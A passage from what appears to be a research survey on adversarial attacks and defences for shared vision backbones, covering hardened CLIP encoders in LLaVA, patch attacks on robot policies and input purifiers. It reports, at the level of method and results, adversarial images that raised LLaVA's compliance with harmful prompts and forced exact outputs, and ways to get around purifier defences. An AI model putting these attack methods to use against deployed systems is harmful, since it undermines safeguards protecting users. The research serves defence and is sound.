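| DINO | Ban and Dong | 98.3% | 24.4% | 98.4% |
| MAE | Downstream Transfer Attack | 96.4% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
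| MAE | Ban and Dong | 96.5% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

Training on the universal perturbation made the AugReg and DINO models almost immune to it but still vulnerable to the other attack. A model can become robust to one fixed pattern without its features becoming stable in general. Training on separate perturbations for each image protected against both attacks, but clean accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than with training on the universal perturbation.

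Either kind of training worked with MAE. Both attacks disturb the earliest layers of an MAE backbone, so their examples are probably more alike than on the other two backbones. An adopter who tests only with the attack used in training would miss the failures on those two.

### Examples made on a hardened backbone

Zheng and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of a robust backbone against examples made on that backbone. They used XCiT, a type of vision transformer, adversarially trained on ImageNet at 8/255. They adapted it to new tasks by ordinary fine-tuning and attacked at 10/255.

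The error rate stayed below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. The same attack had produced average error rates of 93% and 95% on ordinary vision transformers. The architectures differ, but the drop is large enough to suggest that hardening a backbone can help defend against backbone-only attackers even when the adopter trains on clean images.

LoRA models had an error rate almost ten points higher than fully fine-tuned models, although their clean accuracy was similar. The same pattern had appeared with most ordinary backbones.

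This result is consistent with the white-box experiments in which full fine-tuning removed most of a backbone's robustness. Adversarial examples made on a hardened backbone may be weak because its features are hard to move, so even a fragile adapted model could resist them. If so, an attacker could fine-tune a copy of the hardened backbone on clean images, which would remove much of its robustness, and make the examples on that copy. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this attack.

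### Missing adaptive attacks

The tests of Gen-AF, ZePAD and training on Downstream Transfer Attack examples include no adaptive attacker. All three defences raise accuracy against known attacks made on public backbones. PubDef also raised accuracy against transfer attacks, but it failed completely under a white-box attack.

A white-box test would be straightforward for all three. The researchers could run PGD on the finished model's loss, using its tuned weights. For ZePAD, the attack would have to include all three networks and the vote, but the gradient can pass through all of them. The easiest way to fool ZePAD might be to make one network very confident in the wrong answer, since the vote would then give that network the most weight.

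An attacker without the adapted weights could also tailor an attack to these defences. Gen-AF and ZePAD are published, so the attacker could use the same training on the public backbone, with images similar to the adopter's, and make adversarial examples on the resulting model. This would test whether the defence works when only the adopter's exact weights and data are secret.

ZePAD's attack detector needs the same kind of test. It flags an image when the tuned networks are more confident than the clean one by at least 0.1. With encoders tuned on CIFAR-10, it was right 82.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 63.9% on house numbers. An attacker who knew the rule could add a penalty to keep the difference in confidence below 0.1.

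## Hardened vision encoders inside language and robot systems

Many systems connect a vision encoder to a language model that answers questions about images, or to a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The language model or policy is far larger than a linear head, and it could have its own weaknesses that hardening the encoder can't fix.

So far, hardening the vision encoder has given these systems useful but partial protection, even against attackers who have all of the system's weights. The protection weakens when an attacker perturbs images more than the attacks used in training did. It also can't stop a language model from complying with a harmful request that doesn't rely on an altered image.

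### Why the encoder's features have to stay the same

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these studies use, passes images through CLIP's image encoder. A small projection network converts the encoder's output into inputs for Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. OpenFlamingo connects a CLIP encoder to a different language model through extra attention layers.

Developers of such systems usually freeze the encoder. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) describes the same choice in two earlier models, Flamingo and BLIP-2. Freezing saves the computation of retraining the encoder and preserves what CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. It also leaves the public encoder unchanged inside the finished system, as linear probing does.

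A developer could in principle harden CLIP once for everyone to swap into their existing systems, provided the new encoder produces features close to the original's. The projection network and the language model have learned to use the original features, so if the new ones differ, the system will misread ordinary images until somebody retrains the rest of it.

### TeCoA and FARE

CLIP also has a text encoder, ψ, which lets it classify images without task-specific training. It compares the image's features with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the description with the highest cosine similarity. Ordinary adversarial training disrupts this match between images and text. *Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025) reviews an experiment in which adversarial training on ImageNet made CLIP more robust on that data set but nearly destroyed its accuracy on 15 others.

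Mao and colleagues proposed a remedy, TeCoA, in 2023. It keeps the text encoder fixed and uses ImageNet's class descriptions as the targets of adversarial training. For an attacked image z with the correct description t_y, the loss is

−log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(tₖ))) )

where φ is the image encoder and the sum covers all the class descriptions. Mao and colleagues used two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), later researchers got better results from TeCoA with ten steps, fewer epochs and a different optimiser.

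Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two problems with TeCoA. It protects only the match between images and ImageNet's descriptions, so the features of other kinds of image can become badly distorted. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a feature vector. If training changes an image's features from (3, 4) to (6, 8), every cosine similarity stays the same, but LLaVA's projection network receives values twice as large as before.

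Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. Its loss for an image x is

L(φ, x) = max over z, with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, of ‖φ(z) − φ_org(x)‖₂²

where φ_org is the original, frozen encoder. PGD looks for the altered image whose features lie furthest from the original encoder's clean features, and training then pulls those features back.

The same loss also limits how far the features of clean images move, because the unaltered image is one of the permitted values of z. If the largest distance is r, the new encoder's features for both the clean and the attacked image lie within r of the features that the rest of the system was built to use. The linear head in the earlier example tolerates a shift of 1.5, so an r of 1.0 would preserve its prediction in both cases. A language model has no such simple tolerance, so the evidence for FARE comes from testing it against attacks.

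Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 2r divided by the length of the original feature vector. With a length of 10 and an r of 0.5, for example, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

FARE trains on ImageNet for two epochs, which takes about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original pre-training. A developer can therefore harden an existing encoder with much less computation than adversarial training throughout pre-training would take.

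### The first results in language models

Schlarmann and colleagues put the hardened encoders into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else. The table shows their LLaVA results for captioning everyday photographs from COCO and for answering a standard set of questions about images. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The question score is percent accuracy.

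| Encoder and training budget | Captions: clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Questions: clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

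At the same training budget, FARE always preserved more clean performance than TeCoA. It was also more robust on captioning, and the two were about equally robust on question answering. Even the best system lost more than half its caption score under attacks at 4/255.

The hardened encoders did better against attacks that tried to make LLaVA output an exact text, such as a link to a website or advice to sell stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six texts on 25 images each. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP at both 2/255 and 4/255, and none succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255. The attack ran for 10,000 steps. Running it for only 500 was much less successful, so a quick test could make an undefended system look safer than it is.

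Adversarial images made against OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP transferred to LLaVA, reducing its caption score to 25.5, although the two systems use different language models. When LLaVA had a FARE encoder, the same images left its score at 109 to 116, about as high as on clean images. This shows that FARE resists examples made on the original CLIP. The test didn't cover an attacker who downloads the FARE encoder, which is also public, and makes new examples on it.

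Hardening reduced clean accuracy more on most other data sets than on ImageNet. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lost 4.5 points on ImageNet, but its accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. Across 13 data sets other than ImageNet, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 61.1% with FARE and 54.2% with TeCoA. LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that weren't in the image. Its score on a test of such errors fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA.

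FARE doesn't always outperform TeCoA. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, compared them on nine classification tasks with a smaller CLIP model and a budget of 1/255. On every task, TeCoA had higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy than FARE. Robust accuracy averaged 21.1% for TeCoA and 17.8% for FARE, while clean accuracy averaged 33.9% for TeCoA, 46.6% for FARE and 59.6% for the original CLIP.

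### LORE and the drift of clean features

FARE's loss preserves clean features only if training makes that loss small. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) found that clean accuracy dropped sharply early in FARE training, especially at budgets of 8/255 and 10/255. The encoder could lose some of its pretrained knowledge before becoming robust.

LORE adds an explicit limit on how far the clean features may move:

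‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖φ_org(x)‖²

If the original feature vector has length 10 and ρ is 0.1, the clean features may move at most √10, or about 3.2. During training, a small extra network gives each image a weight for this limit. The weight rises when the image's features move past the limit and falls when they stay within it. A larger ρ allows more robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

LORE had higher accuracy than FARE in most tests, both on clean images and under attack. With a small CLIP model trained at 4/255, average clean accuracy over 13 data sets was 50.2% with LORE and 44.7% with FARE. Accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 22.5% with LORE and 18.2% with FARE.

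LORE also worked on DINOv2, which has no text encoder. Khodabandeh and colleagues hardened the backbone at 8/255 while keeping an ImageNet classification head fixed. On the base-sized model, LORE reached 80.5% clean accuracy and 21.8% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 69.4% and 16.0% for FARE. The main tests cover classification, so they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a language-model system.

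Researchers are still looking for better ways to limit the drift. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a limit that varies by image, depending on how the original text encoder responds.

### Giving up compatibility with CLIP

Malik, Naseer and Khan argue in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) that keeping an encoder close to CLIP's original features limits how robust it can become. They took encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained without this restriction and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them.

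Training a full system for every candidate would take a lot of computation, so they first used a cheaper alignment test. They trained a single linear layer, W, to convert a robust encoder's features into CLIP's by minimising

1 − cos( φ_CLIP(x), W φ_robust(x) )

They then classified images by comparing the converted features with CLIP's text features and attacked this classifier at a budget of 1/255. High accuracy under attack suggests that the encoder's features are robust and easy to relate to language.

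Two very large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, did well. Their developers had adversarially trained them on a web-scale set of images and captions, then on labelled ImageNet images. Encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet did much worse.

Malik and colleagues built the selected encoders into LLaVA using its ordinary two-stage training. The first stage trains the projection network on image-caption pairs. The second trains both the projection network and the language model to follow instructions about images, using low-rank adaptation for the language model. They also tried AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as LLaVA's usual encoder and had the web-scale adversarial training but not the ImageNet stage.

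The table shows averages over two caption sets and four question sets. The attacks are a demanding white-box series against the whole system at 8/255.

| Encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
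| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial tuning of the rest | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L performed almost as well as CLIP on clean images and had about three times FARE's caption score under attack. The projection network and the language model were trained only on clean images, so the robustness came from the encoder. This is the strongest evidence so far that a robust backbone can protect a much larger model built on it.

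Çağatan and colleagues suspected that attacks on their segmentation models mainly exploited the large network on top of the backbone. The language model doesn't seem to create the same problem in the systems Malik and colleagues tested. They compared the features the language model received from clean and attacked images. The cosine similarity was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 in the adversarially tuned system with AdvXLCLIP-L, so the hardened encoder had removed most of the disturbance before it reached the language model.

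These comparisons depend heavily on the strength of the attack. FARE's average caption score was 39.0 under a single run of APGD, three times its score under the full series of attacks at the same budget.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pre-training has to include text and that scale alone isn't enough, but their evidence for this is weaker. The image-only encoder in the table was smaller and had far less training data than the AdvXL encoders, so its poor results could come from either difference. A fair test would need an encoder adversarially trained on images alone at web scale. The alignment test also needs more checking, since only three of the encoders it ranked appear in the main comparison of full systems.

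They also ran adversarial training during the second stage, attacking the whole system at 4/255 and updating only the projection network and the language model. This improved robustness modestly when they started from AdvXLCLIP-L, but when they started from ordinary CLIP, it cut the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left no robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues had seen similar failures in classifiers trained with a fixed perturbation budget and prevented many of them by raising the budget gradually, which might help here too.

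When Malik and colleagues also updated the robust encoder during adversarial tuning, the caption score under attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1. Anyone using such an encoder should probably leave it frozen, even if they have the resources for adversarial training.

### Patches against robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually pre-train a base model and then fine-tune it for particular tasks. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could use the base model to make the fine-tuned models fail.

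The attack uses a square patch that covers about 5% of the camera image. The attacker needs only the encoders' weights to design the patch, and doesn't need to know what kind of robot the policy controls. One part of the loss pushes the image features away from their clean values, and the other disrupts their similarity to the instruction's features.

The researchers tested three policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that failed, averaged over four groups of tasks.

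| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Patch made on the base model | Patch made on the fine-tuned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 75.1 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 46.1 |

Patches made on the base model transferred to all three policies, but they were much weaker than patches made on the fine-tuned policy. Some of the harm came just from having a distracting square in view. For π0, the base-model patch raised the failure rate only 4.5 points more than random noise did.

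OpenVLA uses one camera, while the other two models also use one on the robot's wrist, which may explain part of their resistance. The patches often looked like robot arms. Xu, Koh and colleagues think the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance because an arm is visible in nearly every training image.

Their defence fine-tunes OpenVLA's image encoder and leaves the rest of the policy alone. Its loss resembles FARE's, with a separate term for clean images:

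½ · ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖² + ½ · ‖φ(x with patch) − φ_org(x)‖²

Here φ_org is the encoder before hardening. Training uses every intermediate version of the patch as the attack develops. It restarts the patch from noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist just one pattern.

| Patch | Failures before hardening | Failures after hardening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
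| Random | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Encoder attack | 100.0% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |

The defence reduced failures from UADA and UPA, two earlier attacks that use gradients through the whole policy, without training on either. Hardening worked best on tasks that test spatial relations, where the failure rate under the encoder attack fell to 39.4%. On the longest tasks, 91.2% of attempts still failed.

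Xu, Koh and colleagues don't say whether they made new patches against the hardened encoder. If they reused the old ones, an attacker who had the new weights might cause more failures than the table shows. They also don't report how the hardened policy handled patches made on the base model, so the study demonstrates the backbone-only threat without testing a defence against it. All the tests were in simulation.

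### Which attackers the tests covered

Except for the transfer test between OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, the language-model tests were white-box tests of the whole system. Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attacks and the attacks behind both tables of LLaVA scores used gradients from the language model's output back to the image. In the robot study, UADA and UPA used the whole policy before hardening, but the results after hardening may not be white-box because the detail about new patches is missing.

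None of these tests made adversarial examples using only a hardened public encoder and then tried them on a complete system, as a backbone-only attacker would. A system should normally score at least as well against such an attacker as it does under white-box attack. But Arakelyan and colleagues found that an attack on features could change a model's output more than a white-box attack did, so a direct test would still be worthwhile.

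### Where a hardened encoder doesn't help

Hardening an encoder against small, deliberate changes to pixels can make it worse at other kinds of difficult image. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models, including four FARE and two TeCoA encoders. One test used ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs that people usually recognise but standard classifiers get wrong. Another used photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a cat labelled "dog".

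The hardened CLIP models scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the mislabelled objects, both lower than ordinary CLIP. The two groups were comparable on standard ImageNet, but this is a poor guide to their accuracy on other images, because TeCoA and FARE train on ImageNet and, on average, lose more accuracy on other data sets. Khodabandeh and colleagues also found that FARE made CLIP considerably worse on images with ordinary damage such as blur, while LORE lost much less accuracy.

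The audit mainly used frozen encoders with separate parts added for each task, so it doesn't measure how a fully trained system such as Malik and colleagues' LLaVA would behave. It also doesn't show that hardening causes every failure, since written words often misled ordinary CLIP too. But if a system processes many unusual photographs and faces few attacks, a FARE or TeCoA encoder could easily do more harm than good.

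An attacker can also pair harmful prompts with images designed to make the model comply. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts, first with unaltered images and then with adversarial ones. The table shows how many prompts produced harmful output. Both hardened encoders were trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Image budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
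| 0 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

About a third of the prompts succeeded with no change to the image. Hardening the encoder made no difference to these, because the weakness was in the language model. Hardening removed most of the additional harm from images altered by up to 32/255, eight times the limit used in training. At 64/255, more than half the prompts succeeded despite the hardening.

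Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness, since better attacks could appear. Results from targeted attacks support that caution. FARE had stopped every attempt to force an exact text at 4/255, but the same kind of attack largely succeeded when Malik and colleagues tried it on their own FARE model at 8/255. Their systems with AdvXLCLIP-L still resisted it at 8/255.

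## Tests of input purification in front of a shared backbone

An input purifier processes each image before it reaches the backbone. It doesn't change the backbone's weights, so an adopter can add one to a finished system, and a single purifier can protect every head that uses the same backbone.

In tests where the attacker ignored the purifier, purifiers often restored most of the accuracy lost to the attack. Many of these gains shrank, and some vanished, when attackers accounted for the purifier in computing the attack. An attacker who has the backbone but not the fine-tuned model can often do this too, because many purifiers are also public. One kind of purifier comes with a robustness guarantee, but the guarantee covers only small perturbations and requires thousands of passes per image.

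### Adding noise and removing it

Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. The purifier adds enough noise to drown the perturbation, then has the model reconstruct a clean image. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, tested a version with a single denoising step:

x_t = √α · (x + noise), where the noise has standard deviation σ = √((1 − α)/α)

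x̂ = D(x_t, t)

D is the diffusion model, and t is a position in its noise schedule. Later positions have a smaller α and therefore more noise. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an α of 0.8 gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 40 times the size of a 3/255 change. The model learned from ordinary photographs, so it is unlikely to put the perturbation back.

More noise hides more of the perturbation, but it also hides details that the adopter needs. Suppose a purifier receives a single feature, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and returns whichever of those values is closer. An attack moves a dog to −0.2. Without noise, the purifier turns every attacked dog into a cat. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 first reduces this to 66% of attacked dogs, but also turns 2% of unaltered dogs into cats. With a standard deviation of 2, the purifier turns 54% of attacked dogs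 and 31% of unaltered dogs into cats. Real images contain many clues to their class, so the trade-off is usually less severe.

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, was published with a theorem that clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the purified image still belongs to the original class.

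### What denoising costs each task

Most tests of diffusion purifiers had covered only classification. Belousov and colleagues put an existing diffusion model in front of DINOv2 and measured performance on four tasks, using 224-by-224-pixel images. The table shows results on clean images. Lower numbers are better for depth estimation, which predicts how far away each part of a scene is.

| Task | Small DINOv2, no purifier | Small, low noise | Small, high noise | Large DINOv2, no purifier | Large, high noise |
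|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% | 97.5% | 83.5% |
| Segmentation score | 79.3 | 79.0 | 61.3 | 76.9 | 63.2 |
| Depth error | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Retrieval precision | 84.5% | 83.8% | 62.0% | 88.9% | 66.5% |

High-noise denoising reduced performance more on the other tasks than on classification. It raised the large model's depth error by 57% and lowered both models' retrieval precision by about a quarter. In one photograph, it removed a boat completely, which left the segmentation map empty. Someone who tested a purifier only on classification would underestimate how much it harms other tasks that use the same backbone.

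The denoising also changed the features considerably. In the classification test, the small model's features before and after high-noise denoising had a cosine similarity of only 0.60. Heads trained on purified images might work better with the changed features, but the study didn't test this.

Low-noise denoising avoided nearly all this damage but gave little protection. Classification accuracy with it was 46.3% under PGD and only 2.2% under the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA). SIA makes several copies of an image, applies random changes such as flips, shifts and noise to blocks of each copy, and averages the gradients. The resulting perturbations tend to still work after the image is processed, even if the attacker doesn't know how it will be processed.

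The study also tried attacks that passed the image through the denoiser while searching for a perturbation. These weakened the low-noise defence further, but the high-noise one held up. However, each attack step used a single new random sample of noise. With so much noise, one sample is a poor guide to which change will work on average, so the test may have overestimated the high-noise defence.

### Dithering and blur

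*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tests a purifier that needs much less computation. The purifier reduces each colour channel to a few brightness levels with Floyd–Steinberg dithering and can then blur the result.

With three levels, each colour value becomes 0, 127.5 or 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, which is 27.5 too bright. Dithering compensates by darkening neighbouring pixels it hasn't processed yet. The pixel to the right takes 7/16 of the correction, or about 12, and three pixels in the next row share the rest. Individual pixels change a lot, but the average brightness of a small area stays roughly the same.

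The perturbation budget was 3/255. The attacker had the weights of the small DINOv2 and its heads but ignored the purifier. Each table cell gives the result on clean images, then under SIA, the strongest of the three attacks.

| Purifier | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score | Depth error | Retrieval precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 / 0.4 | 79.3 / 21.3 | 0.55 / 4.11 | 84.5 / 0.6 |
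| JPEG compression | 94.6 / 2.8 | 78.6 / 25.6 | 0.57 / 3.62 | 84.6 / 12.8 |
| Blur | 90.8 / 69.7 | 71.2 / 57.5 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 82.1 / 75.1 |
| High-noise diffusion | 80.6 / 79.4 | 61.3 / 61.5 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 62.0 / 58.2 |
| Dithering, three levels | 91.7 / 75.2 | 73.0 / 60.8 | 0.59 / 0.87 | 77.1 / 72.0 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8 / 79.6 | 72.1 / 64.6 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 77.1 / 71.7 |

In classification, dithering with blur matched high-noise diffusion on attacked images and did much better on clean ones. It also beat diffusion in segmentation and retrieval, and performed about as well as diffusion on depth estimation under attack.

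Blur alone raised classification accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 69.7%, and dithering added another ten points. In retrieval, blur alone did better than blur with dithering, both on clean images and under attack.

The number of levels matters a lot when there is no blur. Two levels cut clean classification accuracy to 27.5%, while eight levels preserved it but left only 6.4% accuracy under SIA. Rounding colours to three levels without passing on the errors did worse than dithering, reaching 85.9% clean accuracy and 65.7% under attack.

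Larger backbones handled the dithering better. With three levels and no blur, retrieval precision under SIA was 72.0% for the small DINOv2, 82.8% for the base model and 88.9% for the large one, which equals the large model's precision on clean images without a purifier. Adding blur lowered the large model's precision under attack to 83.2%, so the best setting for one backbone may be wrong for another.

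Belousov and colleagues also tested PaliGemma, which connects a frozen SigLIP image encoder to a language model. They attacked only the encoder's features, as a backbone-only attacker would. SIA cut accuracy on open-ended questions from 77.1% to 32.7%. Blur alone raised it to 61.5%, and combining blur with three-level dithering raised it only slightly more, to 61.7%. High-noise diffusion raised it to 50.4%.

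The paper argues that adversarial training can't help a frozen encoder like this one unless someone retrains the whole system. That claim is too strong, because FARE is a form of adversarial training that doesn't require retraining the whole system. Still, a blur filter takes far less work to install than FARE.

### Testing dithering against an informed attacker

Dithering is hard to attack with gradients because the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. The adaptive version of SIA used a straight-through estimator, which dithers the image on the forward pass and ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient. Belousov and colleagues tried five settings for the number of levels, dithering either at every step of the attack or at about half the steps, and reported the worst result for each defence.

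With three-level dithering and blur, performance fell only slightly: classification accuracy went from 79.6% to 77.3%, the segmentation score from 64.6 to 63.2, and retrieval precision from 71.7% to 70.8%. With four-level dithering and no blur, classification accuracy fell from 55.4% to 45.9%.

The adaptive attack, as described, accounts for the dithering but not the blur. Blur is a fixed weighted average of neighbouring pixels, so an attacker could model it exactly and compute gradients through it. According to the study, the blur absorbs what survives the dithering, but the attacker in this test didn't know about the blur.

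The attack was also weak when it applied dithering at every step, since even the undefended model kept 91.6% accuracy on the resulting images. A smoother perturbation might work better. Dithering and blur both preserve average brightness over small areas, so a change that varies slowly across the image should pass through them largely intact.

### CLIPure

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, purify CLIP's feature vector instead of the pixels. They argue that feature space is easier to clean because it has fewer dimensions and attacked inputs stand out more from clean ones. Their theory gives a lower limit on a quantity they call purification risk:

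risk ≥ ½ · E[ ‖∇ log p(x_adv)‖² · σ²Δt ] − KL( p_adv ‖ p_clean )

p_adv and p_clean describe the distributions of attacked and clean inputs, and σ²Δt depends on the amount of noise. The first term is small when the probability changes smoothly from one input to the next. The second lowers the limit when attacked inputs differ clearly from clean ones. A low limit allows a low risk but doesn't show that a particular purifier achieves it.

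CLIPure rescales an image's feature vector to length 1, then adjusts it step by step to make it more like the features of an ordinary image. One version measures this likeness with a diffusion model trained on CLIP features. The other uses the cosine similarity between the image's features and those of the unfinished caption "a photo of a," and is much faster because it needs no image generator.

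The reported accuracy under AutoAttack was 91.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier defence, and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 59.6%. Neither result required training on the data set.

CLIPure wouldn't protect every head on a shared backbone even if those results had held up. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested it with LLaVA in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, and the caption score under attack at 4/255 was 3.4, compared with 3.1 for no defence. They think it helped so little because CLIPure cleans only the vector that summarises the whole image, while the language model relies mainly on the vectors for separate parts of the image.

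### Attacking through the purifier

To attack a purified model properly, an attacker must find the change to the original image that does the most harm after purification. This means computing the gradient through the head, the backbone and every step of the purifier. A diffusion purifier may take hundreds of steps and gives a different result on each run, so early tests used shortcuts.

Attackers can replace the purifier's gradient with that of a simpler function, a shortcut called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Another shortcut approximates the gradient of a long denoising process without storing all its steps. Attackers handle the purifier's randomness separately by averaging gradients over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), but averaging doesn't fix a gradient that is badly wrong.

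Lee and Kim made this criticism in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023). They proposed running the denoising in fewer, longer steps during the attack, so that the attacker could calculate the gradient through all of them. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce DiffPure's scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which were 81.45% accuracy under BPDA with averaging but only 46.84% under PGD with averaging.

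DiffBreak (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) makes smooth, low-frequency changes to an image and uses a measure of visual similarity to keep them hard to see. Denoisers have trouble removing these changes because the changes resemble ordinary variation in a photograph. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) ran this attack on CIFAR-10 and found 0.0% accuracy for both a version of DiffPure and a one-step denoiser.

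DiffBreak sets no fixed limit on the change to each colour value, so its success rate isn't comparable with results at a limit of 3/255. But it casts doubt on the high-noise denoiser in front of DINOv2, which also used a single step and wasn't tested against this kind of attack.

Wesego and Rooshenas also found a flaw in the tests of CLIPure. Each CLIPure step has the form

z_new = z − η · ∇L(z)

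where L is the loss that the purifier is trying to reduce and η is the step size. A small change in z therefore reaches the next step multiplied by

I − η · ∇²L(z)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L holds the second derivatives of the loss. By default, PyTorch, the software that many researchers use for neural networks, treats the purifier's gradient as a constant and drops the second term. The attacker then sees a purifier that doesn't react to changes in its input.

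Suppose a purifier halves the first of two features at each of ten steps and leaves the second unchanged. The head gives the features weights of 10 and 1. The purifier shrinks a change in the first feature about 1,000 times before it reaches the head, so the first feature's effect is about 0.01 per unit, compared with 1 for the second. An attacker who drops the second term, and so ignores the purifier's scaling, would estimate the effects as 10 and 1 and use nearly the whole budget on the wrong feature.

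When the term missing from the attack was restored, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.1% to 0.0% for the faster version of CLIPure and from 88.0% to 0.0% for the other. The original figures were high because of the error in the attack and are not evidence of robustness.

### NADD and TARO

Two purifiers from 2026 came with tests designed to avoid these mistakes. NADD, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses much more noise than DiffPure. To preserve the original content, it steers the denoised image towards a random point in a ring around the input. The inner edge of the ring keeps the purifier from copying the perturbation back, and the outer edge preserves the subject of the picture. The steering has to stop before the last stage of denoising, because robust accuracy was close to zero when it continued to the end.

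NADD needs at most 38 denoising steps, few enough for the attacker to compute the full gradient. On ImageNet, it had 76.2% clean accuracy and 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, two points better than the best earlier purifier. Purifying an image took 1.08 seconds on a recent graphics processor, versus 47 seconds for the earlier method.

On CIFAR-10, NADD's ranking depends on the attack. At 8/255, it scored 71.1% under AutoAttack but 59.5% under PGD with averaging. The best adversarially trained model of the same size in the comparison scored 63.4% under AutoAttack and 66.0% under PGD. NADD therefore scores higher if only AutoAttack counts, but lower if each model is judged by its worst result. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed specifically against NADD to future work.

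TARO, the method of Wesego and Rooshenas, adjusts the image over about 20 steps. At each step it adds a small and a large amount of noise to separate copies of the image, denoises both and combines the results:

target = coarse + γ · (fine − coarse)

The coarse result comes from the noisier copy and retains less of the attack, while the fine result keeps more detail. If γ is 1.4 and the two results give a pixel values of 100 and 110, its target value is 114. TARO then moves the image towards the target and repeats the process.

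A variant, TARO-AA, also uses a second network that has learned what adversarial perturbations look like. The table compares both versions with two earlier purifiers on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The PGD attack approximated the gradient through the purifier, while AutoAttack used the full gradient. Both attacks averaged over random runs.

| Purifier | Accuracy under PGD, approximate gradient | Accuracy under AutoAttack, full gradient |
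|---|---|---|
| Score-Opt | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| AAOpt | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| TARO | 88.3% | 71.1% |
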